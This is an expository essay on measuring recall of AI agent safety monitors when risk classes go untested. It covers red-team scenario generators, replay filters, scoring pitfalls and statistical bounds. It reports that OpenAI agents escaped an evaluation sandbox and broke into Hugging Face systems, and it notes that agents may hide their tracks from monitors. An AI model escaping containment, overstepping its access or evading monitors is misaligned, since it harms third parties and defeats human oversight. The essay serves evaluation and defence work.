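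In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) choose what their tests will cover before they look for failures. Their program starts from the tools an agent can use. For each broad risk category, a language model lists six specific outcomes. Under "leak sensitive information", for example, it might list leaking a password or a social security number. The model then writes five test cases for each outcome. It sees the earlier cases for that outcome, and each new one must lead the agent through different steps or change the malicious content in its surroundings. With 16 agents and four categories per agent, the total is 1,920 cases.

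The 30 cases for an agent and category used an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote all 30 independently in one step. If an agent resists a case, a second model rewrites it up to three times and is instructed to keep the same category, outcome and sequence of tool calls. An outcome that produces no failures therefore keeps its five cases, whereas CART would move on from that outcome.

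The instruction to keep the outcome matters because a rewrite can succeed more easily by switching to a different risk. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to do the rewriting, it received 1 point for a successful attack and up to 0.4 for staying faithful to the original case. The points for faithfulness discourage the model from drifting to another risk but don't rule it out.

Planning a fixed set of cases for each outcome still doesn't guarantee that any of them will produce the risky behaviour. In tests on 384 of the cases, the trained model elicited the behaviour in 53.8% to 88.0% of them, depending on the agent. For the most resistant agent, 46% of the planned cases failed to produce it after three attempts. If each case failed independently at that rate, all five cases for an outcome would fail about 2% of the time. But failures probably cluster, because an agent that refuses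 to leak a password in one setting is likely to refuse in others. The share of outcomes with no successful case could therefore be much higher.

### Filters that keep only reliable scenarios

Some scenarios fail because they are badly built. A file may be missing, or the agent may never open the message with the hidden instructions. Evaluators therefore often try scenarios out and drop those that don't work. But a broken scenario can look the same in a trial as a sound one that the agent rarely falls for, because nothing dangerous happens in either case.

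Kuang and colleagues filter their scenarios by replaying each one three times. A generator first writes an ordinary task for the user, the malicious content, the files and settings of the environment, and a check for the intended effect. The program then freezes this package and uses the same model and harness for every replay. A replay succeeds only if the agent reaches the malicious content, takes the intended action and produces the effect. The program keeps a scenario only if at least two replays succeed. It doesn't count runs that break down for technical reasons, and repeats them after a repair.

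If a scenario works with probability $p$ each time, all three replays succeed with probability $p^3$, and exactly two succeed with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The chance of passing the filter is the sum of the two:

$$P(\text{pass}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| Chance that the scenario works in one run | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.03% |

The filter widens existing gaps between classes. Suppose each of the company's 100 scenarios per class works with a probability equal to that class's elicitation rate. The filter would keep about 65 scenarios for exfiltration, 22 for destructive actions, probably one or none for credential misuse, and almost certainly none for the other two classes. Exfiltration has 12 times as many cases as credential misuse without the filter, and about 90 times as many scenarios with it.

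This calculation assumes that all the scenarios in a class are equally likely to elicit the failure. If 5 of the 100 credential scenarios elicited it every time and the rest never did, the elicitation rate would still be 5%, but the filter would keep all five. The filter therefore removes failures that an agent commits occasionally, but not those it commits reliably in a few situations.

In EvoRiskBench, when a scenario fails the filter, the generator receives a summary of what went wrong and revises the scenario for the same pair of entry point and effect. It can't swap a difficult pair for an easy one, and the finished benchmark has ten scenarios for each of the 45 pairs. This prevents pairs from going missing if the generator has enough attempts. If the revisions never raised the chance of success above 5%, the generator would need about 138 candidates for each one that passed.

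Retries don't recover the occasional failures within a pair, because every scenario still has to work at least twice in three runs. An action that an agent takes in 5% of the situations that could lead to it can be common in a product with millions of users, so tests of a monitor should include it. Which scenarios pass the filter also depends on the agent used to build the benchmark. Every scenario worked at least twice on that agent, but the set as a whole had a success rate of 4.44% with Claude Opus 5.

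The company could check whether a scenario is broken by running a short script that logs in to the test shop and buys something with the dummy card. If the purchase goes through, the scenario works, and the company has no reason to drop it even if the agent rarely takes the opportunity to buy.

### Real use as a scenario generator

Evaluators can also let ordinary users produce the scenarios and look at what the monitor finds. They then don't have to guess how an agent might misbehave, but they can't control which risk classes occur.

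In March 2026 OpenAI published results of this kind in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Its monitor is a language model that reads trajectories, which are the full records of what an agent saw, did and wrote in its reasoning. The monitor raises alerts for people to review rather than blocking commands as Auto-review does. In tens of millions of trajectories, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity.

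Zero alerts at the highest severity could mean that no such event took place. It could also mean that some did and the monitor missed them. If there were $E$ events and the monitor caught each one independently with probability $r$, the chance of no alert would be

$$P(\text{no alerts}) = (1-r)^E$$

If there were three events, the monitor would miss all three 12.5% of the time with a recall of 50%, and 73% of the time with a recall of 10%. If it couldn't recognise that kind of event, its recall would be zero and it would never raise an alert for one, even across tens of millions of trajectories. The moderate alerts show that it catches some misbehaviour, but severe misbehaviour may look different.

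OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with reports from its employees and found that the monitor had flagged everything they reported, as well as behaviour that nobody had reported. This is evidence only about events that people noticed. Suppose agents misbehave 40 times. In ten cases something visibly breaks and an employee reports it. The monitor flags all ten and finds another five, while the remaining 25 go undetected. The monitor has flagged every reported case and more, but its recall is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.

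People and monitors may well miss the same events, since an agent that hides its tracks does so from both. If employees reported no events of the highest severity, the monitor's agreement with them can't be measured for that class.

A planted test can show whether a monitor flagged nothing because severe misbehaviour was rare or because the monitor missed it. The evaluator writes or stages trajectories that contain severe misbehaviour, mixes them with ordinary ones and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 95 of 100, the absence of flags on real traffic is good evidence that similar events were rare, but if it flags none, that absence is no evidence. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases for Auto-review, but that is a different monitor, so its recall can't be used to estimate this one's.

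Past alerts are also a poor source of new test cases. If the company turned its monitor's alerts into a test set, the set would contain only events the monitor had already caught, and the same monitor would score close to 100%. To find the misses, someone has to read trajectories that raised no alert. When events are rare, a random sample of those trajectories will usually contain no misses.

A monitor can also produce zero alerts because it never receives the relevant events. A product may not send certain actions to its monitor, or a company may leave whole kinds of work unmonitored. OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but that figure doesn't cover other kinds of work.

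In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI says in its August report that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads", which include evaluations like this one. The incident shows that a serious event could occur outside the area where OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring. It happened after the March post, so it doesn't show that the zero was wrong.

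People can also misjudge an alert. A network security tool had flagged related activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A count of severe alerts therefore depends on both what people and software detect and how they grade it.

OpenAI now aims to monitor all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that in preliminary experiments Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both claims are the company's own and concern an incident it had already studied. Still, the incident has given OpenAI real cases of severe misbehaviour on which to measure what a monitor catches, which the March figures couldn't provide.

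## What summary scores do with a class that has no cases

In the invented company's results, two of the five classes, security settings and purchases, have "no value" in the recall column. A table can leave those cells blank, but anyone computing an average has to either give the two classes a number or leave them out. That choice can move this company's average by 40 points without any change in the monitor.

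### Zero divided by zero

The test contains no unauthorised purchases, so recall for that class is 0/0, which is undefined because every number multiplied by 0 gives 0. The test results are consistent with a monitor that stops every unauthorised purchase and with one that stops none.

A program that averages recalls still needs an instruction for this case. In scikit-learn, the user gives it through a setting called *zero_division*. The documentation for version 1.6 lists four options:

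| Setting | Recall of a class with no cases |
|---|---|
| "warn" (the default) | 0, and the program raises a warning |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| NaN ("not a number") | NaN, and averages leave the class out |

The warning appears where the code runs. The engineer may see it, but readers of the published score won't unless the engineer mentions it.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) explicitly defines precision, recall and F1 (a score that combines the two) as zero whenever a denominator is zero. The paper also shows that two different formulas share the name "macro F1" and can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same results. Readers therefore may not be able to tell from the name of an average which formula produced it, let alone what value was used for a class with no cases.

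### Averaging the company's results

The company's published figure of 92.5% is pooled (or micro-averaged) recall, the number of dangerous actions caught divided by the total number in the test.

The unweighted mean, or macro-averaged recall, gives every class the same weight. The company can get three different values, depending on whether it leaves out the empty classes, counts them as 0 or counts them as 1:

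$$\frac{95+90+70}{3} = 85\% \qquad \frac{95+90+70+0+0}{5} = 51\% \qquad \frac{95+90+70+100+100}{5} = 91\%$$

None of these scores measures how the monitor does on security settings or purchases. If the company tested both and its other results stayed the same, the five-class mean could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Leaving the two classes out gives the same mean as filling in 85% for each, so anyone who reads the 85% as a score for all five classes is assuming that the monitor does as well on the untested classes as on the average tested one.

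Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets the unweighted mean as an estimate of the probability that the classifier gets a case right when the class is picked at random and the case is then picked at random from that class. If the company picks the purchases class, it has no case to draw.

Opitz also shows that the unweighted mean of recalls stays the same when classes become more or less common, as long as the classifier makes the same proportion of errors within each class. This makes the mean attractive for uneven data. However, the argument relies on multiplying the number of cases in each class by a positive factor. A class with no cases would still have none, so the result applies only to classes that already have cases.

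A third kind of average weights each class by its support. For the company, with $r_4$ and $r_5$ standing for the unknown recalls of the two empty classes, it is

$$0.70 \times 95\% + 0.25 \times 90\% + 0.05 \times 70\% + 0 \times r_4 + 0 \times r_5 = 92.5\%$$

Empty classes have a weight of zero, so the weighted mean is 92.5% whatever recall values are assigned to them. It equals pooled recall, because a class's recall multiplied by its support is the number of cases caught. Weighting therefore reproduces the figure the company already had, though the word "weighted" may suggest a correction for uneven classes. An engineer who gets a mean of 51% from a monitor that seems to work well will probably look for the cause, but a mean of 92.5% gives no reason to look. The support counts would reveal the problem, but scikit-learn doesn't return them when the user asks for an average.

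The average also depends on whether the user supplies a list of classes. Without one, scikit-learn uses every label that occurs among the true answers or the predictions. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the company's monitor named a class for every action and that its 75 errors were all mix-ups between the three tested classes. Without a list, the unweighted mean is 85%, and scikit-learn raises no warning, because the other two classes appear in neither the true answers nor the predictions.

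Now suppose the monitor had labelled one of the misclassified exfiltration attempts as a purchase instead. The number of errors is unchanged, but purchases now appear among the predictions, so the program includes that class in the average with a recall of 0. The mean falls to 255/4, or about 64%. If the company passes the full list of five classes to the program, the mean is 51% in both cases, and the warning appears.

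There is a reasonable argument for counting empty classes as 0. Suppose the company removed its 50 credential misuse cases, the class on which the monitor does worst:

| Summary | With the credential cases | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Mean over the tested classes | 85% | 92.5% |
| Five-class mean, empty classes count as 1 | 91% | 97% |
| Five-class mean, empty classes count as 0 | 51% | 37% |

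The company gains by testing less under the first three measures. Counting empty classes as 0 removes that incentive, because dropping a class can't raise the score and testing a previously untested one can't lower it.

The drawback is that the score then mixes the quality of the monitor with the completeness of the test. A rival monitor that caught 55% of the cases in each of the five classes would average 55%, ahead of the company's 51%, yet be worse on every class the company tested. A customer can't tell from the two averages which monitor misses more and which was tested on fewer classes.

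### Empty rows and empty columns

In the confusion matrix of a classifier that outputs labels, an untested class has an empty row, and a class that the classifier never outputs has an empty column. The two conditions leave different scores undefined:

| Condition | Recall | Precision | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty row, but the classifier sometimes outputs the class | Undefined | 0 | False alarms for the class |
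| Empty column, but the test has true cases | 0 | Undefined | Failure to name any of them |
| Both empty | Undefined | Undefined | Only the absence of false alarms |

When a class has no true cases, every prediction of it is wrong, so even an excellent classifier would get a precision of 0 after a single false alarm. That 0 therefore doesn't measure the classifier's skill. The number of false alarms is more useful, because it shows how often the classifier predicts the class when it is absent.

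Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, report a large empty column. OWASP is a security organisation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, and Lambros and Wilson lead its list for applications built on language models. To compare the experts' ranking with records of real incidents, they needed classifiers to sort the incidents into 20 risk categories. Some incidents, such as those involving a biased hiring tool, don't stem from a weakness in a language model and belong under "out of scope".

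One reviewer sorted 1,200 incidents by hand to check the classifiers. About 38% (some 456) were out of scope. The baseline classifier puts every incident into one of the 20 categories, so its recall for out-of-scope incidents is 0%. A newer model reached 49% on the same incidents.

An analyst can often correct a count for imperfect recall. If a classifier finds half the cases of a class and raises no false alarms, doubling its count gives a fair estimate of the true number. But if the classifier never outputs the class, the count is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this limit and conclude that it inflates the counts of some other categories without changing the ranking of risks.

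The baseline still had the best balanced accuracy, which is recall averaged over classes. It scored 0.863, and the four newer models scored between 0.691 and 0.744. Yet a classifier that never predicts a class containing 38% of the cases can label at most 62% of all cases correctly. If out of scope counts as one of 21 classes, missing every out-of-scope case lowers balanced accuracy by less than five points.

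The 38% depends on the judgement of one reviewer, who is also an author, and the analysis isn't peer-reviewed. A different reviewer might find a different share. Recall would still be 0% as long as at least one incident was out of scope.

A reported precision of zero can also mean either that the classifier never predicted the class or that it was wrong every time it did. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on sorting 105 simulated driving videos into normal traffic, near-misses and collisions. The published percentages imply that 74 videos were normal, 25 near-misses and 6 collisions. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest accuracy, 70.48%, because it called every video normal, and so it missed all 31 dangerous ones. It never predicted a collision, so its precision for that class is 0/0. Another model predicted three collisions and was wrong each time, so its precision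 is 0/3. The paper reports both as 0.00.

### A row emptied by the labelling standard

An empty row can come from the labels rather than the choice of cases. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a model to sort breast tumours into six subtypes by their gene activity. They tested it on 987 patients from another collection, whose labels follow a standard that has only five of those subtypes and leaves out claudin-low.

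The claudin-low row is empty because the labelling standard has no claudin-low label, not because of how the tumours were sampled. A tumour that would be labelled claudin-low under the six-subtype standard gets one of the other five labels.

The model predicted claudin-low for 75 of the 987 patients, and all 75 predictions counted as errors. Its accuracy was 73.76%. Liu and colleagues then removed claudin-low from the model's options, so that it gave its next most likely answer. Accuracy rose to 79.74% without retraining.

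The higher figure is a fair measure of how well the model separates the five subtypes. A model trained without the claudin-low patients scored about the same, 80.04%. The lower figure includes a penalty for predictions that can't be confirmed from the labels. Some of the 75 predictions might be correct by the six-subtype standard. Neither figure measures the model's recall on claudin-low tumours.

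Averages over classes changed even when the predictions didn't. Macro F1, here the mean of the F1 scores of all classes, was 0.585 over six subtypes and 0.702 over five. The five tested subtypes contribute the same total to both, and only the divisor changes. For a single class,

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions of the class} + \text{true cases of the class}}$$

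The model's 75 false alarms for claudin-low give an F1 of 0/(75 + 0), which is 0. If the model had never predicted claudin-low, F1 would have been 0/0, which is undefined. A single false alarm would have given the same 0 as 75.

Liu and colleagues also tried to discover the missing subtype from the model's predictions, without using the labelling standard. One method starts with the share of each subtype in the training data and uses those shares to adjust the predictions. It then updates the shares from the adjusted predictions and repeats both steps until the shares stop changing. The method estimated that 7.5% of the patients had claudin-low tumours, although none had that label. The model sometimes mistakes other tumours for claudin-low, and those mistakes look much like real cases of a rare subtype.

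Two other detectors also failed. One of them reported missing subtypes in 27 of 30 simulated collections that had all six.

In simulations, the first method turned out to be better than it had seemed, because the original scoring mishandled division by zero. Liu and colleagues scored each detector with F1, which is 0/0 when a detector correctly answers that no subtype is missing, and their code recorded this as 0. They corrected the scoring and ran 720 simulated collections. The method identified exactly which subtypes were missing, if any, in 55% of them. It raised a false alarm in 17 of the 120 collections that had all six subtypes.

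The method worked almost perfectly when the new patients resembled the training patients, but much less well when both their gene activity and the mix of subtypes differed. Evaluators can seldom rule out such differences when they apply a classifier somewhere new. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend taking the list of possible labels from the data's documentation.

Another simulation labelled every Luminal B tumour as Luminal A, a similar subtype. Accuracy was 79.43%, which doesn't look alarming, but removing Luminal B from the model's options would have raised it by 12 points. The invented company's taggers would hide purchases in the same way if they labelled them as exfiltration.

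### What a balanced test costs

If the company used a quota of 200 cases per class to fill its two empty rows, its pooled recall would equal the unweighted mean. For the three classes already tested, pooled recall would then be 85% instead of 92.5% with the same monitor.

Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, found a large effect of this kind. They had a medical AI model sort small images of bowel tissue into nine types and varied the form of answer they asked for. In one prompt, they asked for a probability for each type and told the model not to reason or choose an answer. They tested this prompt on 1,800 images, 200 of each type, and on the other images from the same source.

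The score was the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which shows whether a model is more often right when it is more confident. Coverage is the share of images on which someone accepts the model's answer. The curve plots accuracy on the image with the most confident answer, then on the two with the most confident answers, and so on until all the images are included. The area is the average of these accuracies.

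Suppose a model gets two of four images right. If those are its two most confident answers, the successive accuracies are 100%, 100%, 67% and 50%, and the area is 0.79. If they are its two least confident, the accuracies are 0%, 0%, 33% and 50%, and the area is 0.21. A random order gives 0.50 on average, the same as the model's overall accuracy. The area therefore depends both on how often the model is right and on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

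For the nine-probability prompt, the area was 0.1828 on the balanced sample and 0.3184 on the remaining 4,921 images. The balanced sample had a larger share of the tissue types on which this prompt fails, which made a poor result look worse. The model gave the same answer for about three-quarters of the images in the balanced sample and never used two of the nine types, which left two empty columns. The accuracy of a model that always gives one answer is the share of images of that type, which is 11% on a balanced sample of nine types.

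Balancing can also reverse a comparison. On one balanced sample, a prompt that asked for the three most likely types was about 5 points more accurate than one that asked for a single type, but it was 2.6 points less accurate on the full set the sample came from.

In response, Sinhal and colleagues made it a rule to check any result from a balanced sample on the natural mix of tissue types before describing it as a property of the model, the clinical centre or the prompt. They must also state in every table which mix it uses. "Natural" here means the mix in the image collection, which may differ from the mix in a hospital laboratory, so the check detects distortions from balancing but not those already in the collection.

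For the company, a quota's drawback is its effect on the overall score. Recall for a single class doesn't depend on how many cases the other classes have, so 200 purchase cases would give the company a usable figure for purchases. To forecast performance in real use from five such figures, it would also need to know how often each class occurs in deployment, which a quota can't show.

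## What the numbers allow one to say about an untested class

The invented company tested no purchase cases, so its results are consistent with any recall for purchases, from 0 to 100%. The results do narrow the possible range of recall over all five classes together, if the company knows how often each class occurs in use. To say more about purchases, the company has to rely on an expert's judgement or on the monitor's results for other classes.

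### Cases from the class itself

Suppose the monitor misses a share $q$ of unauthorised purchases. If the test cases are independent, the probability that it catches all $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any miss rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest miss rate that remains is the 95% upper bound:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

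The approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, as long as the report covers more than 30 patients.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Radiologists give 167 patients a new contrast agent, and none has a serious reaction. The upper bound on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so 167 patients without one are far too few to show that the new agent is as safe.

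If the company ran 200 purchase cases and the monitor missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.5%, which means a recall of at least 98.5%. With no cases, $n$ is zero and $(1-q)^0 = 1$ for any miss rate $q$ below 100%. Even a very bad monitor would then show no misses, so the bound is 100%.

The same formula gives the number of cases needed to support a claim. The last column shows how many the company needs if it wants to allow for one miss.

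| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to choose the column before it starts testing. If it runs 59 cases, sees a miss and then extends the test to 93, it gives a poor monitor two chances to pass. To pass reliably, the monitor also needs a true recall well above the claimed level. A monitor with a true recall of 99% would get through 59 cases without a miss only 55% of the time.

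Claims about several classes require more cases in each class than a claim about one. If recall were just under 95% in each of five classes, the chance that at least one would pass a 59-case test without a miss would be about 22%. With 90 cases per class, it would be just under 5%.

These numbers are valid only if the cases are independent draws from the class in question, so the 665 exfiltration attempts that the monitor caught don't count towards the 59 purchase cases.

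Variations on a template aren't independent. If the company writes 60 purchase cases from six templates, and the monitor catches either every version of a template or none, a test with no misses is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%, compared with about 5% for 60 independent cases. Long sessions cause a similar problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, limit their statistical model to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use make later outcomes depend on earlier ones. A coding agent has both, so ten attempted purchases in one session may provide much less evidence than ten in separate sessions.

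### A bound on overall recall

Overall recall in real use is the average of the class recalls, weighted by the deployment mix. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the same kind of sum for self-driving cars. They multiply the failure probability in each type of driving scenario by how often that type occurs on the road, then add the results.

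Suppose the company knows its deployment mix. Each tested class adds its weight times its recall to the overall recall. An untested class adds between zero, if the monitor misses every case, and its full weight, if the monitor catches them all.

| Risk class | Share in deployment | Recall in the test | Contribution to overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 30% | 95% | 28.5 points |
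| Destructive actions | 30% | 90% | 27 points |
| Credential misuse | 20% | 70% | 14 points |
| Weakening of security settings | 15% | no value | 0 to 15 points |
| Unauthorised purchases | 5% | no value | 0 to 5 points |
| All dangerous actions | 100% | | 69.5 to 89.5 points |

With $w_k$ for the share of class $k$ in deployment and $r_k$ for its recall, the bound on overall recall $R$ is

$$\sum_{\text{tested}} w_k r_k \;\le\; R \;\le\; \sum_{\text{tested}} w_k r_k + \sum_{\text{untested}} w_k$$

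The monitor's overall recall is between 69.5% and 89.5%. Even if it stopped every purchase and every change to security settings, its recall would be below the published 92.5%, mainly because credential misuse, its weakest tested class, makes up 5% of the test but 20% of the dangerous actions in deployment.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the same kind of bound for data with missing outcomes. The width of the bound equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 20%. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

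This calculation treats the three measured recalls as exact, but they are estimates, and the one for credential misuse is based on only 50 cases. Allowing roughly for sampling error widens the range by about three points at each end, to about 67–92%.

More testing of the same three classes would shrink that allowance, but the 20 points would remain even after a million more exfiltration attempts. Manski separates the two problems because larger samples reduce statistical imprecision, while filling a gap in what the data cover requires different data or an added assumption. A large enough test of security settings would remove 15 of the 20 points, and a test of purchases would remove the other five.

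Some statisticians consider such bounds too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers and gave them up because they were often very conservative. The objection would apply to a monitor whose untested classes made up 80% of the dangerous actions in use. In the company's case, the bound is narrow enough to show that the published figure is too high as a forecast for all five classes.

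Anyone who wants a single number has to assume something about the untested classes. The most common assumption in statistics is that data are "missing at random", so that unseen outcomes resemble observed ones. Here that is the transfer assumption, that performance on tested classes also holds for untested ones. The company would divide 69.5% by 80%, the share of dangerous actions that belong to tested classes, and report 86.9%. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, points out that the data can't test this assumption. If it is wrong, the true figure could be as much as 17 points lower.

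He suggests using the midpoint of the bound when someone needs a single estimate without making an assumption. For the company, the midpoint is 79.5%, which is off by at most 10 points, apart from sampling error.

Weaker assumptions give intermediate results. If the company had good reason to believe that the monitor catches at least half the cases in each untested class, the range would narrow to 79.5% to 89.5%. Stronger assumptions allow sharper conclusions but make them less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Whether it is reasonable to expect similar performance across classes depends on how the monitor works and can't be determined from the test counts.

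If the company doesn't know its deployment mix, the bound is much wider. All the dangerous actions in use could be purchases, and overall recall could then be anything from 0% to 100%. Knowing part of the mix narrows the bound. Suppose the company knows only that the two untested classes make up 20% of dangerous actions. In the worst case, all the rest are credential misuse and the monitor catches nothing in the untested classes, so recall is 56%. In the best case, all the rest are exfiltration and the monitor catches everything in the untested classes, so recall is 96%.

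The mix can also change after the company has measured it. Zhao and colleagues note this problem for self-driving cars, which encounter new roads and roadworks. For a monitor, some of the change may be deliberate, because an attacker who discovers that the monitor never stops purchases will attempt more of them. The company's forecast would then need to consider recall on the weakest class, which could be as low as zero if any class is untested.

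### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics can produce an estimate for purchases without any purchase cases. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about the monitor's recall before the test. The results then turn the prior into a posterior, which expresses what that person should believe afterwards. For recall $r$,

$$\text{posterior}(r) \propto \text{prior}(r) \times r^{\text{caught}} \times (1-r)^{\text{missed}}$$

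With no cases, both exponents are zero and the last two factors equal 1. The posterior is the same as the prior.

A uniform prior treats every recall between 0% and 100% as equally likely. Without data, it gives an expected recall of 50%, a 95% interval from 2.5% to 97.5%, and a 10% chance that recall is above 90%. These numbers give no information about the monitor, because they would be the same for any monitor that nobody had tested on purchases, including one that blocks everything.

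The uniform prior is a beta distribution. Winkler and colleagues explain that a beta prior is equivalent to having already seen a certain number of cases. A Beta(9, 1) prior for recall is like having seen nine catches and one miss, so its mean is 90%. Each new catch adds one to the first number, and each new miss adds one to the second. The table compares three people with different priors, before any purchase cases and after 59 without a miss.

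| Prior for recall | Expected recall with no cases | After 59 catches and no miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 87% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 98% |
| Optimist, Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 99% |

The sceptic and the optimist are 80 points apart before the test and about 12 points apart after 59 cases. Without any cases, they stay 80 points apart, and if a report gives only the optimist's 90%, readers can't tell it from a measured result.

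Statisticians sometimes try to avoid the choice by using a prior meant to be neutral, but there are several. Another common one is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which also has a mean of 50% but puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It gives a 20% chance that recall on purchases is above 90%, twice the chance under the uniform prior. Winkler and colleagues found that such priors still give different results after a small test. With no adverse events in ten trials, the 95% upper limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which of these priors one uses.

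Using a set of priors at least shows the disagreement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues update a range of plausible priors and report the resulting range of posteriors. For purchases, the posterior range would be the same as the prior range, for instance from the sceptic's 10% to the optimist's 90%.

Zhao and colleagues discuss a related method, conservative Bayesian inference, in which an expert specifies only part of a prior and the analyst takes the most pessimistic result consistent with it. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the monitor catches at least half of unauthorised purchases and won't commit to anything more. In the most pessimistic case, recall is exactly 50% with probability 0.9 and zero with probability 0.1. Expected recall is then 45%, based only on the engineer's judgement.

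### Borrowing from the tested classes

A hierarchical model assumes that the recalls of different classes come from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from the tested classes and uses it to predict recall for untested ones, such as purchases.

For classes with some data, this approach is called partial pooling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which uses it to decide when an evaluation has run enough trials, places it between two extremes. Complete pooling would treat the company's three tested classes as having the same recall, and no pooling would estimate each one entirely from its own cases. Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the common average, most of all for the classes with the fewest cases. The estimate for credential misuse, which has 50 cases, would rise somewhat from 70%, while the estimate for exfiltration, which has 700, would hardly change. For a class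 with no cases, the estimate comes entirely from the other classes.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain such a prediction is. The three measured recalls are 95%, 90% and 70%, with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 13.2 points. If class recalls followed a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth class would be

$$85 \pm 4.30 \times 13.2 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 85 \pm 66$$

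The factor 4.30 comes from the $t$ distribution, which is used because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the interval runs from about 19% to 100%.

The lower end of the interval depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, which doesn't fit percentages near 100% well. If the company repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(r/(1-r))$, a common way to keep estimates between 0% and 100%, the interval runs from about 4% to 99.9%. On either scale, the monitor could stop nearly all purchases or miss most of them.

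The interval is wide because the company has tested only three classes. Its 1,000 cases are enough to estimate recall well within those classes, but three classes give little information about how much recall varies from class to class. With ten tested classes that had the same mean and spread, the first method would give an interval from about 54% to 100%. A company that wants to predict recall on untested classes therefore gains more from testing additional classes than from adding cases to the old ones.

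A hierarchical model is easier to check when every group has data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had a language model's help with people who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The team fitted models that treated the tasks separately and models that partially pooled them. They chose a partially pooled model using cross-validation, which tests predictions against results left out of the fitting. They could do this because all five tasks had results. There are no results for purchases, so predictions about them can't be checked this way.

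The company could run a similar check on its tested classes by leaving out one at a time. If it had tested only exfiltration and destructive actions, it would have used their average to predict that the monitor would catch 92.5% of credential misuse. The monitor actually caught 70%. One failure doesn't prove that the method is bad, but the company can make only three of these checks.

The model also assumes that the classes are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names wouldn't change anyone's expectations about their recalls before seeing the results. The recalls may still turn out to be very different, as long as nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one to be higher than another. The interval from 19% to 100% already depends on this assumption.

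The way a generator selects classes can give people a reason to expect different recall on the untested ones. A company might have no purchase cases because it had no payment tool when it built its tests. If it wrote the monitor's instructions at the same time, they might not mention payments either, and recall on purchases would probably be lower than on the tested classes. A language model may write plenty of obvious exfiltration attempts but few subtle changes to security settings, and the classes that are hard to generate could also be hard to detect. An untested class can also be easier to detect than the tested ones, for example if testers skipped it because a simple rule already blocks it.

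Exchangeability would be easier to defend if the company had chosen at random which three of its five classes to test, because the choice would then have nothing to do with how well the monitor handles each class. Manski makes a similar point about missing data. He regards an ideal randomised experiment as perhaps the only setting in which scientists agree that "missing at random" is highly credible. Even with random selection, three tested classes would give a wide interval.

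Evaluators also have to decide which classes belong in the same model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let results on Python inform estimates for C++, because both are programming, but treat programming and law as independent. They leave the grouping to the assessor. If the company grouped purchases with exfiltration, its good results on exfiltration would raise the estimate for purchases, which would return to the prior if purchases had their own group.

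### Decisions that can't wait for cases

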